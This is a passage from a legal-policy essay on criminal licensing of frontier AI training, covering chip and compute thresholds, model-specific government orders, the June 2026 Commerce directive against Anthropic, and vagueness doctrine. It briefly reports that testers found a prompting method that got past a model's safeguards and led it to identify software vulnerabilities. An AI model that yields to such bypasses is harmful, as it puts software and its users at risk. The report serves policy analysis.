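The comparison with plutonium is weaker on quantity. The nuclear ban has no minimum, but a ban on possessing even one unlicensed chip would make criminals of many gamers, because Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, scores about 5,300. The danger comes from thousands of chips working together for months. A run of 10^26 operations would take almost sixteen months on 5,000 H100s and 65 years on a hundred. ControlAI would license data centers with as few as a hundred or so H100s, although even a run of 10^25 operations would take more than six years on that many.

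The simplest act to forbid is owning more than a set number of chips without a license. The nuclear rule for mixed materials would carry over easily. If the limit were 5,000 of one chip or 2,000 of a faster one, a company with 3,000 of the first and 1,000 of the second would have 0.6 of one limit and 0.5 of the other. The total is 1.1, which is over 1, so the company would need a license. But the ban would also cover a distributor with a full warehouse and companies that use their chips only to run finished models.

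Forbidding unlicensed pooling, which means connecting chips so that they can train one model, would fit the danger better. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a similar definition for a reporting requirement. It covered machines in a single data center, joined by links of more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s, which could do 10^26 operations in about 23 days at half their rated speed. A limit of 20,000 connected chips, which could do the same number of operations in about four months, would exempt the distributor's warehouse. But it would cover Tesla's Cortex cluster, which has about 50,000 H100s for training driving software, and scientific supercomputers such as Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora, which has more than 60,000 graphics processors.

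There are few operators on that scale, and they have lawyers, so a license requirement would not burden them much. But an operator with a license to run a machine for weather forecasting could start training a general-purpose model on it the next day. The license would therefore have to restrict how the machine is used, and that restriction would require a definition of training.

Many developers rent their chips. If only owners needed licenses, a cloud company would need one and its customers would not. The owner's license could require it to identify large customers and refuse those without licenses of their own. The 2024 Senate bill S. 5616 would have given its proposed office oversight of both "covered integrated circuits" and infrastructure-as-a-service, the industry's term for rented computing. A cloud company with its own license would know the rules better than the waste transporter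 in *Speach* did. The customer's crime would have to be using more than a certain number of chip-hours in a year without a license, which is close to a training license with a threshold measured in hours instead of operations.

### Split companies, joint ventures and newcomers

A developer could try to avoid a license by dividing its work among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier, and point out that courts already look past corporate forms in banking, bankruptcy and labor law. The July FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' spending together, so three sister companies that spent $400 million each would count as having spent $1.2 billion. But read literally, its definition of an affiliate leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, because it mentions only control through an intermediary. Securities regulations cover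 control exercised "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". A judge might overlook the error in a civil case, but a criminal defendant would get the benefit of it. Splitting the work is less effective against a chip license that counts every chip on a network, whoever owns it.

Joint ventures are harder for a developer license to cover. If two companies each own half of a venture and neither controls it, the bill counts only the venture's own revenue and spending, and a new venture may have no revenue. Congress could borrow the test in the Bank Holding Company Act, which treats ownership of 25 percent of a class of voting shares as control. Both parents would then be affiliates, but so might a large investor such as Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. A chip license avoids the question because whoever operates the venture's cluster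 needs the license.

Rented compute causes more trouble for a chip license. If the limit were 5,000 chips, a developer could rent 4,000 from each of five cloud companies. None of the five would know the total, so only the customer could fairly be guilty. Under a developer license, cloud fees count as development spending. The one doubtful case is a cloud company that supplies computing in exchange for shares. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", which probably includes the value of the shares, but the text should be explicit.

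The worst gap in the July text is its treatment of capable newcomers with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. If a company like that had revenue below $50 million, it could spend $5 billion on a model far above the compute threshold without having to register or publish a safety framework. Until it deployed the model, it would have to report only safety incidents. Congress could close the gap by dropping the revenue test, since the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose depends on spending alone. A chip license would also cover such a company before it trained anything, because the company would have to buy or rent the chips first.

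A newcomer with better methods might need very few chips. If it matched the leading models for $50 million, that sum would buy 25 million chip-hours at $2 each, or a year's use of fewer than 3,000 chips. The company would be below the spending triggers, the 10^26 threshold and a limit of 5,000 chips. A limit as low as ControlAI's would cover it, but also many universities and ordinary businesses.

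## The case for orders that name a model

Compute, spending and chip thresholds all determine in advance who needs a license, and a developer with better methods can stay below any of them. A legislature could instead let anyone train and release models until an official orders a particular developer to stop, and make it a crime to disobey the order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued Anthropic an order much like this that named specific models, though naming them settled less than one might expect.

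### Disobedience as the crime

Mining law has had such a crime for decades. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine can order the operator to withdraw the miners at once, and an operator who knowingly disobeys can go to prison for up to a year. The prosecutor needs the order, proof that the operator received it, and evidence that miners were still underground.

If the crime were disobeying an order that names a model, developers would not have to add up training operations or guess how a model compared with rivals' unannounced ones. The order would also be strong evidence of knowledge, which is often the hardest element to prove when a statute says "willfully". The order could be addressed to the executive who decides what the company releases, so the prosecutor would know whom to charge.

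Orders that name a model would also let officials wait for evidence that the model is dangerous. A compute threshold covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. An order can apply to a model of any size the day after someone discovers a dangerous capability, without affecting other developers.

The drawback of orders is that an official has to find a reason to intervene, whereas a license requirement makes the developer persuade an official before it acts. Under a system of orders, a model that nobody in government has examined stays lawful however dangerous it is.

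### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the government had seen the model before release. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities.

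On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, "until further notice", to apply for a license before exporting either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

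Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The letter did cite the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported, but it left out the evidence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not restrict.

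*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later reported that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it.

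The restrictions lasted eighteen days. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organizations from the requirement for Mythos (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small program that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the final letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

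### The export statute behind the letter

The letter's threat of prison came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The US Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* makes it unlawful to violate the Act or any regulation, order or license issued under it. A willful violation carries up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The section also covers anyone who causes, permits or approves a violation, which would include executives.

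Another clause forbids any action taken with intent to evade an order. This helps because even an order that names a model leaves some doubt about what counts as that model. If Anthropic had retrained Fable slightly and sold it under a new name, it could have argued that the letter didn't cover the new version, but a prosecutor could still have charged it with evasion.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export system. Its regulations let it notify a company individually that specific exports need a license, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, says that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly, and privately, to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia received one in 2025. Sending a chip to China is clearly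 an export, so a letter that names the chip and the customer leaves little doubt about what needs a license.

Lutnick's letter was much broader. It cited two provisions. One concerns diversion to military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the letter required a license for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that combination "without precedent", although the law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the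 interagency and public-notice process attached to that provision.

### Whether remote access is an export

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer in San Francisco a copy of Fable's weights, that would probably be a release. It is much less clear that a customer in Toronto who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, since the weights stay on the company's servers.

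But Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. The opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule distinguished release from potential access. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

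Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that access may eventually give away much of what the weights contain, because a rival can put millions of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. But that argument would apply equally to object code, which the regulations exempt. The second, which Rozenshtein finds arguable, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as hacking tools. That would justify controlling particular answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

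A rule that exempts published software and technology creates a further difficulty for Commerce. If giving a subscriber access counts as releasing the model, then selling subscriptions to the general public begins to look like publishing it. That argument is much stronger for Fable than for Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to chosen partners.

The critics have the better reading of the existing rules, but no court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 after losing access to Fable, arguing that no export classification covered a cloud-hosted model, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

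If Anthropic had gone on serving foreign customers, a prosecutor would have had to persuade a court that each customer's access was an export. The letter clearly identified the models, but it defined the forbidden conduct in terms written for goods and documents. Few executives would risk twenty years in prison to test a doubtful interpretation, so in practice companies read an unclear order as broadly as possible. A statute written for AI could avoid this problem by forbidding the developer to give anyone outside the company access to the named model. It should not include conditions that the developer can't check, such as each user's nationality.

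### The general rule that Commerce had withdrawn

Seventeen months earlier, Commerce had tried a general rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, created export classification 4E091. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except models less powerful than the best published one. The rule required a license to send the covered weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or close allies, among others. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

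The classification was far better suited to a crime of acting without a license than the letter was. Commerce published it four months before the compliance date, it applied to every developer, and a company could calculate whether its model was above the threshold. Copying weights to a computer in another country is also a definite act that fits the ordinary idea of an export.

But 4E091 would not have dealt with the government's worry in June, because foreign customers were using Fable over the internet and a control on weights wouldn't have affected them. The exemption for published weights was odder still, since a company needed permission to send a model to one foreign customer but not to post it where every foreign government could download it. The exemption spared publishers a fight over free speech, but it left uncontrolled the kind of release that nobody can reverse.

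Mayer Brown suggests an option between the general rule and the private letter. BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that warrant control but are not yet on its list. BIS could use this category to publish the technical features that concern it, so that all developers would know them. The hard part is describing a dangerous hacking ability in terms that a developer can apply to its own model.

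### Whether licensing arose anyway

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump issued an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of frontier models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the White House had planned a 90-day review window and cut it to 30 days after industry leaders objected. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that the letter imposed the preclearance the order had ruled out.

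As quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the disclaimer provides only that nothing in its section shall be construed to authorize a licensing requirement. It creates no new licensing power, but it doesn't stop Commerce from using powers that Congress granted in 2018, so the letter didn't violate the order even though it contradicted the policy.

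The charge of licensing in disguise rests more on what other companies did next. On June 26 OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes the result as the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, in which officials decide who gets a model first and when everyone else may have it.

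"De facto licensing" is a fair description of how companies now behave. OpenAI was arguably free to refuse the request, since no statute required it to ask and officials say that Anthropic had refused a similar one before the letter came. But OpenAI had just watched the government close down a competitor's best products, and a company in that position would find the request hard to turn down.

Under current criminal law, Anthropic committed no offense by refusing the first request, and OpenAI would have committed none by launching without approval. Only a letter would have made further sales a possible crime. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but a prison term would need a further provision.

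### Reasons, rivals and review

An official who can stop one model without publishing criteria can also do it to help a friend who competes with the developer, or to punish a critic. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. An outsider could not have told from the June letter whether Commerce was applying a standard or acting on a grudge.

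In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. A divided appeals panel in Washington later upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. These cases concerned the Pentagon's actions and do not establish why Commerce acted, but they do show why people doubted Commerce's motives, especially when it left alone other models that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same things.

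The government can have good reasons for keeping evidence secret, since publishing a jailbreak shows others how to use it, but that is a reason to show the evidence to a judge in private. The export statute gives a company little chance to insist on this. It exempts most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging an agency in court. It guarantees a hearing only before Commerce imposes a civil penalty, so a company has to disobey the order first to get that hearing.

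Courts are uneasy about convicting people on orders they had no chance to contest. *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987) concerned men prosecuted for returning to the country after deportation. The Supreme Court held that when an administrative decision plays a critical role in a later criminal case, the defendant must have had some meaningful judicial review of it. An executive charged with disobeying a letter like Lutnick's would rely on *Mendoza-Lopez* as well as the argument about exports.

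### Orders under the proposed laws

Critics of the letter did not necessarily object to stopping models. Five weeks later, three of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick on June 18 were sponsoring bills that would authorize emergency orders. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin backed the FRONTIER Act, whose July text made willfully violating such an order its only crime. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

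Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for failing to have a required shutdown mechanism. The mechanism matters because an order is useless if the company can't carry it out. Ignoring an order for eighteen days would cost at most $360 million, or 0.04 percent of the $900 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in June. A company that size might decide to pay, so a prison term for executives would add considerably to the deterrent.

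The SAFE AI Act draft would pair its emergency power to halt models with government testing. An order based on a failed test would come with a reason, and the developer could dispute the result.

Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge make the final decision on whether to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Commerce would have to petition a federal court and explain why the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than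 it is today, and suspects that it reflects how Anthropic was treated in June.

Calvin's objection is strong, and the missing consideration would be easy to add. Critics of the draft tend to overlook an advantage of using a court, which is that willfully disobeying a federal court's order is already criminal contempt. A judge can impose prison for contempt without any statutory maximum, though a sentence of more than six months requires the offer of a jury trial. Arguing that the judge was wrong is usually no defense. Anyone who receives such an order knows exactly what it requires of them, and an independent person has heard the evidence.

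The drawback is delay, which matters if a model is helping someone attack a power grid. Drug law addresses this by letting the Health Secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard to the public, but the Secretary must then offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing. An AI statute could likewise let an order take effect at once and expire after fourteen days, the usual limit for a temporary restraining order, unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its letter in court by June 26, the day it granted the first exemptions.

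### Acting after the model exists

Even a well-drafted order tends to come late. Fable had been on sale for three days when the letter arrived, and Anthropic could withdraw the model only because the weights were on machines that the company controlled or could shut off to customers. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the same letter on June 12 would have achieved almost nothing. An order also can't retrieve a model that a thief has copied.

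An official could act earlier, and could have in this case, because Anthropic had shown the government the model before launch. An order could forbid a release, or even the rest of a training run. But the official has to know that the model exists, and in June the government knew because the developer cooperated. A system of orders therefore needs a duty to notify the government of new models, which requires the kind of general definition that orders were supposed to make unnecessary. Without that duty, a small company that matched the leading models on 3,000 rented chips would receive no letter, because nobody at Commerce would know its model existed.

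## Whether developers can know they need a license

A developer that receives an order naming its model knows that the order applies to it. The other proposals rely on a general rule that developers must apply to themselves, and supporters and skeptics of these proposals disagree first about whether a developer can tell, before it acts, if it needs a license. Spending and chips are fairly easy to count because companies keep accounts and inventories. Training compute is harder to count, which also affects release licenses, since most release proposals use compute to decide which models need one.

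### Counting a single run

If the developer in the earlier example follows its planned run of 6×10^25 operations with 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26. The developer then needs a license under a law that sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts every stage. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training, in which case this developer would not need one. One of their reasons was that the later stages were small, usually about 1 percent of pre-training and rarely more than 14 percent, but in this example the reinforcement learning is 83 percent of pre-training.

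The developer may also decide to exceed the threshold partway through training. Suppose it first budgeted 3×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9×10^25, then raised the planned total above 10^26 when early results looked promising. Only its plan would have changed, but a law worded like New York's would cover the developer from then on because it intended to exceed the threshold. A criminal statute could require the license before the developer starts the job that will take the total past 10^26.

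It isn't obvious which operations to count in reinforcement learning, because the model may learn from only some of its attempts. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from one attempt in four, the developer uses eight operations per weight to produce attempts for every six it uses for learning. Counting only the learning would cut the 5×10^25 operations to about 2.1×10^25 and the total to 8.1×10^25, so the same work would need no license.

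According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The most detailed official attempt is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under its general rule, providers count all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. A run of 6×10^25 operations is six times the EU's threshold, so the counting rules would not change its status there, but an American statute could borrow them.

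| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the models whose weights the developer merges | Yes |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
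| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. By analogy, it should also count all the attempts in reinforcement learning, which brings the total in the example back to 1.1×10^26.

Developers could exploit some of the exclusions. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Read literally, this exclusion would let a developer that used 2×10^25 operations to generate its own training text lower its total from 1.1×10^26 to 9×10^25 by publishing that text. Failed runs are only partly excluded. If a run goes wrong and the developer restarts from a saved copy, the operations up to that copy plainly count because they shaped the weights. The guidelines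 do not cover the operations lost after that point, though under the general rule they would probably be excluded.

The Commission considers a complete list of what to count infeasible and expects to assess each case individually. Its guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. This much uncertainty is tolerable when miscounting can lead to commercial penalties but not prison. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider or restrict its access to the market.

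The permitted margin of error would also be a problem in a criminal statute. Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent. By that standard, a developer whose estimate falls between about 7.7×10^25 and 1.4×10^26 can't be sure whether it has crossed a 10^26 threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measurement was not critical, because the computation in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for the industry as a whole, which at that rate would pass through the uncertain range in about five months, but it doesn't help an executive facing prosecution over one run.

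### Models built from other models

In distillation, a new model learns from the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. Fair notice is a good reason to leave the teacher's training out of the count, because a startup that learns from a rival's model cannot find out how much computation the rival used to train it. The startup would also have to guess how much computation went into producing the answers it bought, but a bad guess would rarely matter. Even a trillion tokens from a teacher with 200 billion active parameters would add only about 4×10^23 operations.

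Merging combines the weights of existing models, for example by averaging them. The Commission adds up the computation used to make all of them, so merging two models that each took 6×10^25 operations would produce a model counted at 1.2×10^26, although the averaging itself takes almost no computation. If a criminal statute copied that rule without an exception, someone could commit the crime in an afternoon by averaging two downloaded models.

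The guidelines avoid this result with a separate rule for outsiders. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 6×10^25 operations, the line is 2×10^25. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the line is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A startup that adds 5×10^24 operations to such a model is its provider only if it can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training used. That difference is odd, but the rule suits a criminal law quite well, because every modifier knows how much computation it used itself.

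In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) would set the line for fine-tuning at 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model. They calculated from published scaling data that 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's error by about 2 percent, which they took as the smallest improvement clearly not due to chance. For a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, their line falls at 3×10^25, the same as in California's vetoed SB 1047, while the Commission's falls at about 6.7×10^25. Any of the three would give a company fair notice if it knew how much compute the original model took. SB 1047's line was the simplest because it was a fixed number of operations.

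### How closing loopholes can blur the line

Pistillo and Villalobos were mainly concerned with techniques that give a developer a more capable model without more training compute. They estimate that distillation and similar methods can reduce the compute needed by up to about ten times. Model expansion, in which the developer adds untrained weights to a finished model and trains the enlarged version, saved 20 to 76 percent of compute in the experiments they reviewed. The tenfold figure is rough. In one of their comparisons, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, which is only a 2.5-fold reduction, and several others compare model size instead of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure these savings.

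The largest savings in training compute come from using more inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer a request. A developer can have the model make many attempts and keep the best one. By their estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per request makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, where performance keeps improving for longer, 100,000 to a million times the usual amount makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less. A model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used a thousand times the normal computation on each answer.

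A threshold can have a loophole and still be clear. A developer that uses distillation to stay at 8×10^25 operations knows that it is below 10^26. The law may fail to cover a dangerous model, but it has given the developer fair notice. Some remedies that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would risk weakening that notice.

For example, they suggest a threshold ten times lower for models that use distillation. Almost every developer now trains on some text that other models wrote, if only because the internet is full of it, so the law would have to specify how much of it makes a model distilled. They also suggest covering any student model whose teacher model was above the threshold. That works if the same company trained both, but that company already needed a license to train the teacher. If someone else owns the teacher, the student's developer may not know whether it was above the threshold.

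One proposal would account for inference by converting the extra computation into training compute and adding it to the total. But customers often choose how long a model works on a request, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model as many times as they can afford. A developer would therefore need to know, before training, how other people would use the model. The conversion is also rough. In the proposal's worked example, a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations is given as three factors of ten, when it is four.

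A criminal statute would work better if it kept the threshold simple and added a clause, like the one in the export law, that forbids acting with intent to evade. A prosecutor would have to prove that intent, so nobody could commit the offense by misunderstanding a conversion table.

### What fair notice requires

Courts don't require a criminal law to draw a perfect line, but they hold it void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it against whomever they like. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), California police stopped Edward Lawson about fifteen times under a statute that required people wandering the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification. The Supreme Court struck down the statute because each officer could decide what identification was good enough. A crime of training a "dangerous" model without a license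 would give an agency much the same freedom to decide which models are dangerous.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a statute that imposed a fifteen-year minimum sentence on people who illegally possessed guns after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. A felony could count as violent if it involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, guess how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough. The Court held the clause void for vagueness, even though some crimes clearly fell within it. So clear cases, such as a company training its largest model, would not by themselves save a vague AI statute. The Court did not object to laws under which a jury assesses how risky the defendant's actual conduct was. But a court could only imagine the risk of a model that had not yet been trained.

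A compute threshold doesn't have this flaw. Lawyers can dispute which operations count toward it, but they don't have to imagine anything, and most developers are far below it.

Courts also tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A record shop that also sold pipes and other accessories sued, arguing that it couldn't tell which goods needed a license. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance on its face. It reasoned that businesses can consult the law before they act and ask officials what it means, and that a requirement of knowledge can make up for some imprecise wording. The shop's owner had asked, and the village attorney had advised him to clear out one section of the store. A company planning a $100 million training run is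 in a better position to ask than a record shop was. However, the village's fines were capped at $500 a day, and courts expect more precision when the penalty is prison.

### Unfinished guns and unfinished models

The Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) applied a licensing law to products sold unfinished. Manufacturers and dealers need a federal license for firearms, which include any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile. Some companies sold kits of gun parts without licenses, arguing that a kit was not yet a firearm. Someone who had never seen one of these kits, called "Buy Build Shoot", built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes. By seven votes to two, the Court held that the statute covers at least some kits. It conceded that other kits might be too incomplete to count, and left those for later cases.

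A developer could sell an AI equivalent. Suppose it stops a training run at 9.9×10^25 operations and sells the weights, together with the data and program needed to train for another 2×10^24 operations. At the chip speed and price used earlier, a buyer with 5,000 H100s could finish the run in nine or ten days for about $2.3 million. The seller would have spent more than $110 million on its part of the run.

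*VanDerStok* would not automatically cover this sale. The Court reasoned that people use words such as "weapon", "novel" and "table" for unfinished things when their purpose is clear. People don't use "more than 10^26 operations" that way, and a model whose training stops just short of the threshold already works. To cover the sale, the legislature would have to add language about models that can readily be converted into ones above the threshold. The firearms bureau judges readiness by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment needed to finish a gun. For a model, most of these depend on how much computation is left to do, which can be measured.

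Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but acknowledged that the line for gun kits was "not entirely clear" and that honest sellers might have trouble finding it. He was less concerned about the licensing crime because it requires a seller to act "willfully", which protects sellers who don't know the law. The crime of skipping a background check requires only that the seller know the facts, and he thought this could raise a problem of fair notice. He relied on the government's statement that it would probably not charge people who did not know they were breaking the law.

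An AI permit crime should use "willfully" for the same reason. The Court took a similar view of knowledge and vagueness in *McFadden*. But the word would help a company that never added up its training runs and then pleaded ignorance. Courts treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it, though deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. The statute could therefore require every developer above, say, 10^25 operations to keep a running total and have a named executive sign it. The executive would know the total, and so would be fairer to charge than the engineer who starts the last reinforcement learning job, who may not know how much computation the other teams used.

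### Letting an agency define the crime

Training methods change too quickly for Congress to keep rewriting the counting rules. It can leave that work to an agency, within limits set out in the Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991). Adding a drug to the list of controlled substances used to take six to twelve months, and in the meantime chemists legally sold slightly altered versions of listed drugs. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily on thirty days' notice if necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The listing lasted a year and could be extended by six months. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were making a drug called Euphoria at home while it was temporarily listed. They argued that only Congress could make that a crime.

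The Court unanimously upheld the Toubys' convictions. Congress normally has to give an agency only an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court did not decide whether criminal rules need something stricter, because this statute would have met a stricter standard too. The statute specified what the Attorney General had to consider and find, and required public notice. The Toubys could also challenge the listing at their own trial, which Justice Marshall considered constitutionally necessary.

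Congress could write an AI statute on the same pattern. It could let the agency revise the threshold and the counting rules after considering specified evidence, such as test results from models of different sizes, and let defendants challenge the revision at trial. A law that let officials require a license for any model they considered dangerous would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The Court reaffirmed the intelligible-principle test in 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies. But in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), three justices would have struck down a criminal registration law because it gave the Attorney General too much discretion. Copying the limits in *Touby* would therefore be safer than aiming for the constitutional minimum.

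### Notice, safe harbors and advance rulings

The most useful fix is to require notice at a threshold well below the one for a license. Suppose a developer had to notify the agency of any run above 5×10^25 operations and get a license for any run above 10^26. Developers unsure whether a run would cross the higher threshold would already be in touch with the agency, which could settle the count before the run began. Developers could still miscount near the lower threshold, but the penalty there could be a civil fine.

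The European Union already has much of the procedure. A provider whose estimate reaches the threshold has two weeks to send the European Commission the figure, to two significant digits, and explain the calculation. If the estimate falls short, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use in case it crosses the threshold later.

A safe harbor is a rule that protects people who take specified precautions. Here it would protect a developer that used the agency's published method, kept its calculations and honestly arrived at a total below 10^26, even if the true figure turned out to be up to 30 percent higher. After discovering the error, the developer would have a couple of weeks to apply for a license or stop. Raising the threshold by 30 percent would not have the same effect, because developers would plan up to the new threshold. Securities law has a related protection for people who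 follow a regulator's rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

A developer that is still unsure could ask for an advance ruling. In *VanDerStok*, Justice Sotomayor pointed out that gun makers can submit a product to the firearms bureau for classification, and that failing to do so might suggest willfulness. An AI developer could submit its plan for a training run before spending the money. The agency would need a deadline for answering. The Justice Department has thirty days to answer when a company asks whether proposed conduct would violate the foreign bribery law, and a similar period would suit a run that takes months to prepare.

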